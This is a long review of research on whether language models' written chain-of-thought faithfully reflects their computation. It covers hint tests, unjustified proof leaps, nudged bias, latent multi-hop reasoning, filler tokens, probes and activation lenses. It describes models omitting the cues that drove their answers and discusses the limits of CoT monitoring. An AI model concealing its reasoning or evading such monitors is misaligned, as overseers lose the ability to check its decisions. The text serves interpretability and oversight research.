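In these cases the unmentioned cue would be the leaning towards yes or no. But the researchers inferred the leaning from the answers, which makes other explanations harder to rule out. For example, the order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls. If a model recalls the wrong release date for a film and reasons from it, its written reasoning may accurately record how it went wrong. This could explain many of the flagged pairs, since 52% of them in the median model differed only in the facts cited. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models picked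 facts to suit the answer, because a value was often right in one question and wrong in the other. But their third condition already selects pairs whose errors match the leaning. Better evidence comes from the 18% of pairs in which the model cited the same facts both times and changed only the argument.

They also examined solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem is to find all positive integers *n* for which there are positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any larger *n*, although the text contains no such examination. Its final answer, *n* = 1, is correct.

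The researchers looked for these unjustified leaps only in solutions that reached the correct answer, using 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. A model picked out the steps each solution relied on and checked them for obviously invalid deductions, and the researchers reviewed the flagged steps by hand. Models trained to reason at length made fewer of these leaps than the others.

The leaps also occurred on problems from the 2024 contest, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of them. In separate conversations, the strongest models classified the same steps as clearly illogical, so they were able to spot the errors.

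A leap shows that the written proof does not support the answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had an unwritten argument that does support it. Someone who tries a few small cases, sees no solutions and guesses there are none will also be right about *n* = 1. The phrase "careful examination" might refer to work the model did silently, but mathematicians also write this way by convention.

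### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as false. No explanation can include everything that affected an answer, and one that omits the hint may still describe the rest of the process correctly.

They first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the switches were silent. They then applied two other measures to the silent cases:

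- **Filler tokens.** Replace the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning.
- **Unlearning.** Alter the model's parameters so that it "forgets" one written step, then ask for an answer without written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model relied on what that step contained.

By the first measure, more than 20% of the silent cases were faithful in many settings, and up to 72% were in a later test of larger models. By the second measure, at least half were faithful for Llama-3.2-3B on every set of questions. The measures often disagreed. For example, Gemma-3-4b did relatively well on the first and badly on the second.

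These results show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it leaves out the hint. They don't show that the reasoning fairly explains why the model chose that answer, because a made-up justification can affect the answer too. Angdembay and colleagues compared human judgements of 633 pieces of reasoning with a related measure, which removes one step at a time. When comparing a text that people had labelled faithful with one they had labelled unfaithful, the measure ranked the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas a weak answer may depend entirely on the argument written to support it.

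Zaman and Srivastava's second argument uses faithful@k. They sampled each hinted question 128 times and kept the *n* responses that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* responses drawn from them does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor's hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With an answer in the metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option, it barely rose for any of the three.

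They take the rise as a sign that the responses that left out the hint were incomplete, not unfaithful. However, faithful@k rises with *k* whenever any response mentions the hint. If 4 of 40 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88, regardless of why the other 36 omit it.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions occurred at random, the curves for all three hints should have risen similarly. But a hint that models mention once in a thousand responses would also produce a nearly flat curve. The reported mentions are also doubtful, because only 36% of those the judge reported were real, and drawing 16 responses creates 16 chances for a false report.

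Genuine mentions show that the model can put the hint's influence into words. The flat curves are harder to interpret, because a model might be unable to report a hint or might report it only very rarely.

### A nudge at every step

A hint might change the answer without appearing in the argument because the model settles on B at the start and then invents reasons for it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, which they call nudged reasoning. They suggest that the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. If so, the written argument is the model's real reasoning, though biased, with no separate hidden argument behind it.

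Small biases can add up. Suppose a model makes ten independent points about a question, each with a 50% chance of favouring answer B, and answers B if at least six points favour it. It will answer B 38% of the time. If a hint raises the chance for each point to 60%, the model will answer B 63% of the time. A reader who checked the points one by one would have no reason to suspect the hint.

Macar and colleagues tested the idea on 40 questions for which a professor's hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. They asked a version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. For each question, they picked one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and cut its reasoning off after the first sentence, after the second, and so on. They pasted each fragment into a prompt without the hint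 and had the model continue it 100 times.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the fragment got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. A model that had never seen the hint generally continued the argument instead of rejecting it as flawed. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in this model's reasoning, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

Zaman and Srivastava measured the same route with causal mediation analysis. The direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from substituting the reasoning written with the hint while leaving the hint itself out. For example, suppose B starts with a probability of 0.10. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If substituting only the reasoning raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor's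 hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

Neither experiment rules out that the model chose B before it wrote its reasoning. An argument for B will push a reader towards B even if its author had already decided, and a longer excerpt will usually push harder. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit this explanation. They find nudging more likely because more than 80% of the time hints don't change the answer, which would be odd if models simply adopted them. This is some evidence for nudging, but a model might adopt a hint only when it is unsure of the answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know which answer the model had settled on before it wrote its first sentence.

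Nudging also occurs with cues that aren't hints. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, and changed only the name and email address on the CV, using names typical of Black women or of white men. On average, the sentences in the reasoning, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. They estimated this figure with a statistical model, not by altering the sentences. Models almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, so a reader could see much of how the model reached its decision and still miss why it differed between candidates.

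### Can an incomplete explanation still explain?

Barez and colleagues, whose paper Zaman and Srivastava challenge in their title, would not accept the distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning. They call reasoning faithful only if it is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They don't expect it to describe every computation inside the network, but by their definition, leaving out a cause that was enough to change the answer makes the explanation unfaithful.

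One example involves a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. A model works out the sides correctly, but the prompt falsely states that they add up to 32 cm, and the model writes 32 instead of 30. Most of its explanation is accurate, but it doesn't mention the prompt's false statement, which is the only thing that explains the mistake.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning has enough detail if an observer could reach the same answer from it, and an argument for B that omits the professor can pass that test. Barez and colleagues also want explanations to help people predict what a model will do. Someone who read the argument for B would expect the model to choose B without the professor's remark, and would often be wrong. This failure is serious for anyone checking a model for bias, even if every sentence in the argument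 is true.

Barez and colleagues are therefore right that an omission can make an explanation inadequate, but it doesn't show that the model had a hidden chain of reasoning. If the nudging account is correct, the explanation is inadequate because it leaves out a bias, and there may be no further argument behind the answer.

### What the model did with the hint

With enough reruns and a reliable check of the text, the hint test can show that a cue influenced a model's answers and that the model often did not mention it. It shows much less about the computation that led from the cue to the answer. The model might have copied the letter B, favoured B slightly at each step, or reasoned without writing it down that professors are usually right about their own subject. All three would change the answer to B without any mention of the cue, but only the last is hidden reasoning in the ordinary sense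 of an unwritten argument.

Comparing different hints can narrow this down a little. Mehta found that models chose the hinted answer in 40.9% of trials when the prompt attributed it to a textbook, 14.5% when it came from a "domain expert", and 9.1% when 87% of respondents had supposedly chosen it. The source must have made a difference, because all three hints named an option and a model that merely copied the letter should have followed them about equally often. But the models could have weighed how reliable each source was, or the words "according to the textbook" could have usually come before a correct answer in their training data.

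## Do correct answers without written steps show hidden reasoning?

A correct answer without written steps shows hidden reasoning only if the task has no shortcut, the model didn't write out its reasoning, and the answer wasn't a lucky guess. Because the researcher told the model to answer immediately, the lack of written steps also doesn't show whether the model could have stated them.

### Two and three hops in one go

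In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing anything down. In one of Gao's test questions, the model had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Early results mostly supported the prediction. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts and found that the models could not combine two of these facts without writing out any steps.

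More recent models do much better. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports the best measurements in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. The questions use a number from one fact to look up another fact. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops, because Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod. Greenblatt marked the model wrong if it wrote anything before the answer.

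| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer as filler tokens, which are tokens with no bearing on the question. GPT-4, the older model in the comparison, got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

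Without written steps, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, even though Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain the low scores.

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered Gao's uranium question correctly 128 times out of 128, but the question had been public for years, so they might have seen the answer. Their accuracy on new questions of the same form, 85.7% and 89.0%, is better evidence. These questions ask for the sum of two facts, which is easier than a chain, where each lookup depends on the one before, because the model can look up both facts at the same time. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, so that the model needed the total before it could look up the name, accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

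### Ways around the middle step

A model that has seen a question before may remember the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They took school maths problems that a model could solve without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number in each problem, which should have changed the answer. The models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. This figure overstates memorisation somewhat, because about 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged and having ten attempts made it easier to hit the old answer by accident.

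The other 70% is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the researchers counted how often a model repeated the old answer, not how often it got the new one right. A model that gave a wrong new answer would also pass. They also reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and the largest model still solved 76–91% of them, depending on the language. This shows that it hadn't just memorised the wording, but it might have linked a particular set of numbers to an answer. A better control would count correct answers to the altered problems. Greenblatt reduced the risk of memorised answers by having a program combine unrelated facts into questions that had probably never appeared anywhere.

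A model may answer even a new question by association, without recalling the intermediate fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can get from Johansson to the United States without recalling the year 1984, because the two names often occur together. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

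Invented facts are a stricter control, because no existing text connects them to the answer. Balesni and colleagues trained models that could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. The success is good evidence of hidden reasoning. The failure with two invented facts is weaker evidence against it, because models seem to handle facts learned in brief extra training differently from facts learned in their original training.

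A question may also have fewer hops than it appears to. For example, "17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, which would make "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" a one-hop question. Greenblatt tried to avoid phrases like this.

Long calculations can also have shortcuts. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, Maarten Baert (2026) gave OpenAI models chains of arithmetic steps such as "b = b − d", "d = a + 1" and "c = c // b" (division, rounded down), and asked for the final value of one variable. GPT-6 Astra could handle chains roughly four times as long as the next best model. But Baert noticed that on some long, simple chains, Astra seemed to predict the result without doing every step. Division makes this easier, because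 dividing a small positive number by a larger one and rounding down gives 0 whatever came before. Baert wrote new versions using only operations that can produce any value, such as swapping two variables. Every model scored lower, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. Shortcuts therefore account for part of the original result, but they do not explain Astra's lead.

Guessing is the easiest alternative to rule out. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Gemini's 34% on three-hop questions is far above that, but Opus 4's 7% is barely above it, and GPT-4's 3.9% could be guesswork. Wrong answers can also be evidence against guessing. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six facts, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, which a model would rarely do by guessing, since the typical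 total was 288.

With these controls, a high score is good evidence that the model combined the facts somehow. It doesn't show which steps the model took, because different methods can give the same answer, as Claude's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 shows. To find out whether a particular middle fact produced the answer, researchers have to change that fact inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

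### When "don't reason" doesn't work

A model told not to reason may still write out reasoning. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt was closer to its behaviour when told to reason or when told not to. They used two versions of the small open model Qwen3-4B. When told not to reason, the ordinary version wrote about 24 reasoning tokens on average, and the version trained to reason at length wrote about 575. The researchers point out that the second version's "no reasoning" condition was therefore not a baseline without reasoning. A correct answer in that condition is not evidence that the model computed steps it didn't write down.

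Discarding the responses that contain reasoning can overstate how accurate a model is without it, because models tend to write out reasoning on harder problems. Suppose a model can solve all of 500 easy problems and 20% of 500 hard ones without writing any steps, for an accuracy of 60%. If it writes out reasoning on 400 of the hard problems and the researcher discards those responses, 600 remain. The model gets 520 of them right, so its accuracy appears to be 87%.

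Baherwani and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Claude models to write filler tokens before answering arithmetic questions. Opus 4.5 wrote explicit reasoning in about 60% of its responses and Opus 4.6 in about 90%. The researchers prevented this in Opus 4.5 by starting its response with the filler and the word "Answer:", so that it had to continue with a number. Its accuracy then fell from 67.4% to 57.0%. It scored 45.8% without filler, so about half of the apparent benefit had come from selection. Researchers cannot start Opus 4.6's response in this way, so its apparent gain of 30 percentage points is not trustworthy.

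Greenblatt had a similar difficulty with Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users cannot switch off. Greenblatt also wrote the start of the model's response, counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and limited the output to 20 tokens. The service that ran the model might still have failed to report some reasoning. Greenblatt thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the results, partly because Gemini did so badly on four-hop questions, which should have been easy with written reasoning.

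### Extra room to compute

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler tokens can help a model answer correctly, even though the tokens are the same for every question. They trained a very small model to decide whether any three entries in a list added up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens (so that 4 + 9 + 7 counts as 0). With lists of 12 entries, the model got 66% right, close to chance, when it answered at once, and 100% when a row of dots came first.

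The dots help because the model runs every position in the text through all its layers, whatever token is there. A list of 12 entries contains 66 pairs, and each dot's position can add up a different pair at the same time. In the next layer, each position can check whether a third entry completes the sum. The position that produces the answer then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

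Filler tokens such as dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they add hardly any sequential steps. The model cannot feed the finished result at one dot into the lower layers at the next. By the formula for Gemma 3 27B, adding 300 filler tokens to a 100-token prompt raises the limit on sequential operations by only 40, or about a third of one percent. The model should therefore still be unable to solve problems that computer scientists believe are inherently sequential, such as determining whether two points in a large network are connected.

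The small model also learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions that listed the pair sums, which do not depend on each other. It did not learn from dots alone, and it usually failed to learn from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler on ordinary question sets.

Some newer models benefit from filler without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Solving the equations takes several steps in sequence, but these models already have enough layers to solve some of the problems in a single pass. The extra positions may make that same short computation more reliable. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values formed in the same order from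 layer to layer with or without filler, which fits this explanation.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven operations and on four-digit multiplication. A third task, counting variables in computer code, was too easy for most of the models, and the researchers used it mainly to study Qwen3-235B. They report gains of up to 13 percentage points from irrelevant tokens. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no reliable gain on either.

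Filler helps more after the question than before it. On multiplication, a row of "pause" tokens raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points when it followed the question, but by only 1.6 when it came before. At each token, the model can draw only on earlier text, so it cannot use filler before the question to work on it. The larger gain from filler after the question is what we would expect if the model uses those extra tokens to work on the problem.

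However, filler can raise accuracy without helping the model carry out silent steps. Without worked examples in the prompt, filler made of counting tokens raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers stopped the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model cannot have worked on the question at positions that had no access to it, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Filler can also change how a model responds. A list of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers. A gain from filler is therefore evidence of silent steps only if it disappears when the filler positions are cut off from the question.

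### When a model has to write something

A model can perform only a limited number of sequential operations between two readable tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that if a model solves a task that needs more, it must have passed some of its work through the text.

The text may contain very little of the model's computation. Suppose a task needs 30,000 operations in sequence and the model can do at most 11,662 between tokens, the limit for Gemma 3 27B. The model then has to split the work into at least three stretches separated by tokens, so it must write at least two tokens before its answer. A reader may still not be able to follow the solution from those tokens.

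The minimum number of sequential operations a task needs is also hard to determine, and for most everyday tasks it is unknown. Adding 64 numbers takes only six sequential steps if the model adds pairs in parallel, compared with 63 if it adds one number at a time. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, have no such shortcut.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can answer before writing out their reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at various points and asking for the answer immediately. They credited correct answers only to the extent that the answer had not yet appeared in the text. In English, their largest model scored 0.53 on school maths but only 0.06 on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. This suggests the model needed to write out its reasoning on the harder problems. The score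 is a rough guide, though, because text that omits the answer may still contain every step except the last. The score also depends on how early a model writes the answer. A related model scored only 0.11 on the school problems, largely because it tended to write the answer early and then keep checking it.

A model with low depth has to put long reasoning into words, but it may use those words in ways that people can't follow. Sheffield and colleagues' definition of depth counts a chain of thought as readable if the model learned its tokens from human text, even if later training turns the reasoning into gibberish. They chose this definition so that developers could calculate a model's depth before training it.

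The argument also depends on the model's design. Some experimental models feed their activations back into the network in place of a written token. If Gemma 3 27B did this 1,000 times, it could perform more than 11 million sequential operations before producing a readable word. A looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, is a milder case. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra works this way, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and that a larger model would also do more work per token.

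Baert describes a looped design that would remove the limit. If the early loops for one token can use results from the late loops for the previous token, the sequence of hidden steps can grow with the length of the text, even when the text is only filler. According to Baert, OpenAI has not said whether its comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's applies to a single token or a whole response, so outsiders can't tell whether the necessity argument holds for Astra.

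## Does finding a step in the activations show that the model computed it?

When a model answers without writing any steps, researchers can look for the steps in its activations. Finding a step there, such as "spider", doesn't by itself show that the model computed it to reach the answer. The researchers' method may have supplied the word, or the model may represent spiders without having used that representation to answer.

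### How a probe can mislead

To build a probe for "spider", a researcher collects prompts that describe spiders without naming them, along with similar prompts about other animals, and records the model's activations at one layer. Training then finds a weight for each number in the activation, so that the score

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

is high for spiders and low for other animals. The *h*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes spiders from other animals.

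A probe that finds a step's result in the activations may have computed that result itself. Suppose the activations encode the numbers 4 and 17 separately, each in a form that a weighted sum can read out. A probe trained to output their sum can learn to add them, and it will output 21 even if the model never added them. Researchers often restrict probes to weighted sums to limit what the probes can compute, but a weighted sum is enough to add two numbers.

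A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the step. If every prompt about spiders mentions webs, the probe only has to detect the word "web", which is already in the prompt.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the classic check in 2019, which is to train the same kind of probe on a real task, such as telling nouns from verbs, and on a control task that gives each word a random label. The model cannot have computed random labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while another scores 96% and 92%. The second probe's selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 25 for the first, so its higher score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model.

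Control tasks detect memorisation, but they would miss both the probe that adds 4 and 17 and the probe that looks for "web". In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring both a probe's accuracy and the effort it needs to extract the information. Researchers can also train a classifier on the input words alone, as Singh and colleagues did when they re-examined claims of introspection. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the model computed anything.

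To build a probe for each unstated fact, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over prompts that implied the fact in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the facts. Because the clues vary, a spider probe can't rely on the word "web". The probe still shows only that the information is present, and a model may not use what it represents. For example, swapping the model's representation of "Spanish" for "French" made no difference to its Spanish prose.

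### The Jacobian lens

A researcher has to choose what a probe looks for before training it, but the Jacobian lens covers the model's whole vocabulary and needs no labelled examples. It measures which words the model would become more likely to say, immediately or later, if an activation changed slightly.

For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the final activation responds to a tiny change in each number in the earlier one. If raising a number by 0.01 raises a final number by 0.03 in one context and by 0.01 in another, the two entries are 3 and 1, and their average is 2.

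The researchers average over token positions and 1,000 passages of text. A word's role in any one passage largely averages out, which leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say that word. To read a particular activation, they then compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying by J_ℓ converts the activation into the form used in the final layer, and *norm* rescales it. W_U is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the list of the most probable tokens.

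In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones, and "seven" later still. In the last few layers, the readout changed to the rest of "crookedly".

The calculation (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 gave a similar sequence in Opus 4.5. The intermediate results appeared in the order in which one would calculate them, with 21 reaching the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds this result particularly convincing.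 Nanda's team reproduced some of the other results in a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but failed to reproduce the arithmetic one. Nanda thinks a mistake in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities could explain why.

### Why the lens doesn't skip to the answer

Two older lenses also turn activations into lists of words. The *logit lens* applies W_U directly, as if every layer used the final layer's format. The *tuned lens* first applies a conversion trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a question that the model answered with "red" after an unstated middle step, "Mars".

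| Lens | How it converts an activation | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No conversion | Meaningless fragments until about 58% of the way through the layers, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | Trained to predict the output | "red" from about 38% onwards |
| J-lens | Averaged Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens does some of the computation itself instead of only reading out the model's. It learns to predict the model's final output from earlier activations, and this lowers the middle step in its ranking of words. In the early layers, its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from a constant it adds regardless of the input. Among the tuned lens, the logit lens and the J-lens, the tuned lens is the best at predicting the model's next word, and the J-lens is the worst through most of the network. But across six sets of prompts with known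 middle steps, the J-lens was the best at finding those steps.

Nanda explains the difference using basketball as an example. A trained conversion finds whatever tends to appear in the final layer when an earlier layer represents basketball, including ideas that only later layers compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of strengthening that representation very slightly, a change too small to trigger the further processing.

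The J-lens can still list words that the model has merely associated with the text. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of animals beginning with "shark", the readout after "shark" already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". "Spider" might likewise appear because the prompt mentions webs, without being a step towards the answer. The readout also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is working out how many legs a spider has, or from one that has simply read about spiders. So the researchers also swapped "spider" for "ant" and checked whether the answer changed.

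Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction in the activations. There are more of these directions than there are numbers in an activation, so with enough of them one could build almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space with a limit on how many can be used at once:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every *a* zero or greater

Here the *v*'s are J-lens directions, the *a*'s are their strengths, and *k* is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part is the closest match to the activation within this limit. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations, so most of what a model represents lies outside J-space. Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words often appear together. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only one or two of the words were present in any one layer.

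In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model did not compute it.

Some researchers train classifiers on J-lens readouts, which brings back the problems of probes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the readouts to tell faithful written reasoning from unfaithful. Their classifier's accuracy for Qwen3 averaged about 75% over five sets of questions, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. In the unfaithful cases, words about explaining and reporting were more prominent, and words tied to the question faded early. The classifier may therefore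 have learned to recognise a style of reasoning that often goes with unfaithfulness, without detecting the step that the text left out.

### Answers that can be read early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a model's final answer first becomes readable. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems. At each point in the written reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

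- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately, which they call forced answering.
- Another model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and said which answer it indicated, if any.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify an answer. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe had predicted its eventual answer with more than 90% confidence since before the first word. On the science problems, all three methods started near chance and mostly improved together.

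The researchers summarised this with a score that compares how fast each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A score near zero means that the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as that of the probe or forced answering.

| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
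| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. The score also does not measure any constant lead, so even a score of zero would not show that the text kept up with the activations.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. The early probe results are weaker evidence of a decision than this term suggests. On easy questions, the model's final answer is usually correct, so a probe can predict it by detecting which option is correct. That information may be in the activations before the model has chosen an answer. Predicting the answer also took a fairly powerful probe that combined information from many tokens. Simple probes that read one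 token at a time did little better than chance.

Forced answering is a useful second check because the answer comes from the model itself. But the model may compute the answer only after it is interrupted, so this method shows only that it could answer at that point.

Even if the model had already reached an answer, the later text might still matter, because the model could be checking that answer, as people often do. On a question about Python, the probe predicted with 90% confidence an answer that was right for Python 2. The model's text then changed to account for the question being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. A researcher who stopped reading at the 90% prediction would have wrongly concluded that the rest of the text had no effect on the answer.

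Boppana and colleagues also tested stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough. With a 95% threshold on the recall questions, the probe's answers kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. If the model normally got 900 of 1,000 questions right, stopping early would leave 873. The skipped text made little difference to the score, but the 27 lost answers may have depended on it.

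Signs of reconsideration in the text, such as backtracking, occurred in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% of steps in the others. This suggests that some of these signs reflect real uncertainty, although the difference is modest. Changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

These methods could help show whether a model picks the hinted answer before it writes its first sentence or moves towards it as it reasons, which the hint experiments left open. If a probe predicted B at the start when the question included the hint, but not when the same question came without it, that would favour the first explanation.

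### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words leaves a lot of interpretation to the reader. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build each NLA from two language models. The *verbaliser* describes an activation, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The two train together, with a reward based on how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

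This reward encourages informative descriptions, but a description can help the reconstructor by getting the topic right and still include an invented detail. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) finds that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also contain more unsupported details.

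Chen traces part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation were a single number. The descriptions "either 1 or 3" and "about 2, give or take 1" mean different things, but the reconstructor's best guess is 2 for both, with the same expected error. The reward therefore doesn't favour the accurate description. Chen's alternative method rewards descriptions for capturing the whole range of likely activations, which slowed the growth of unsupported details.

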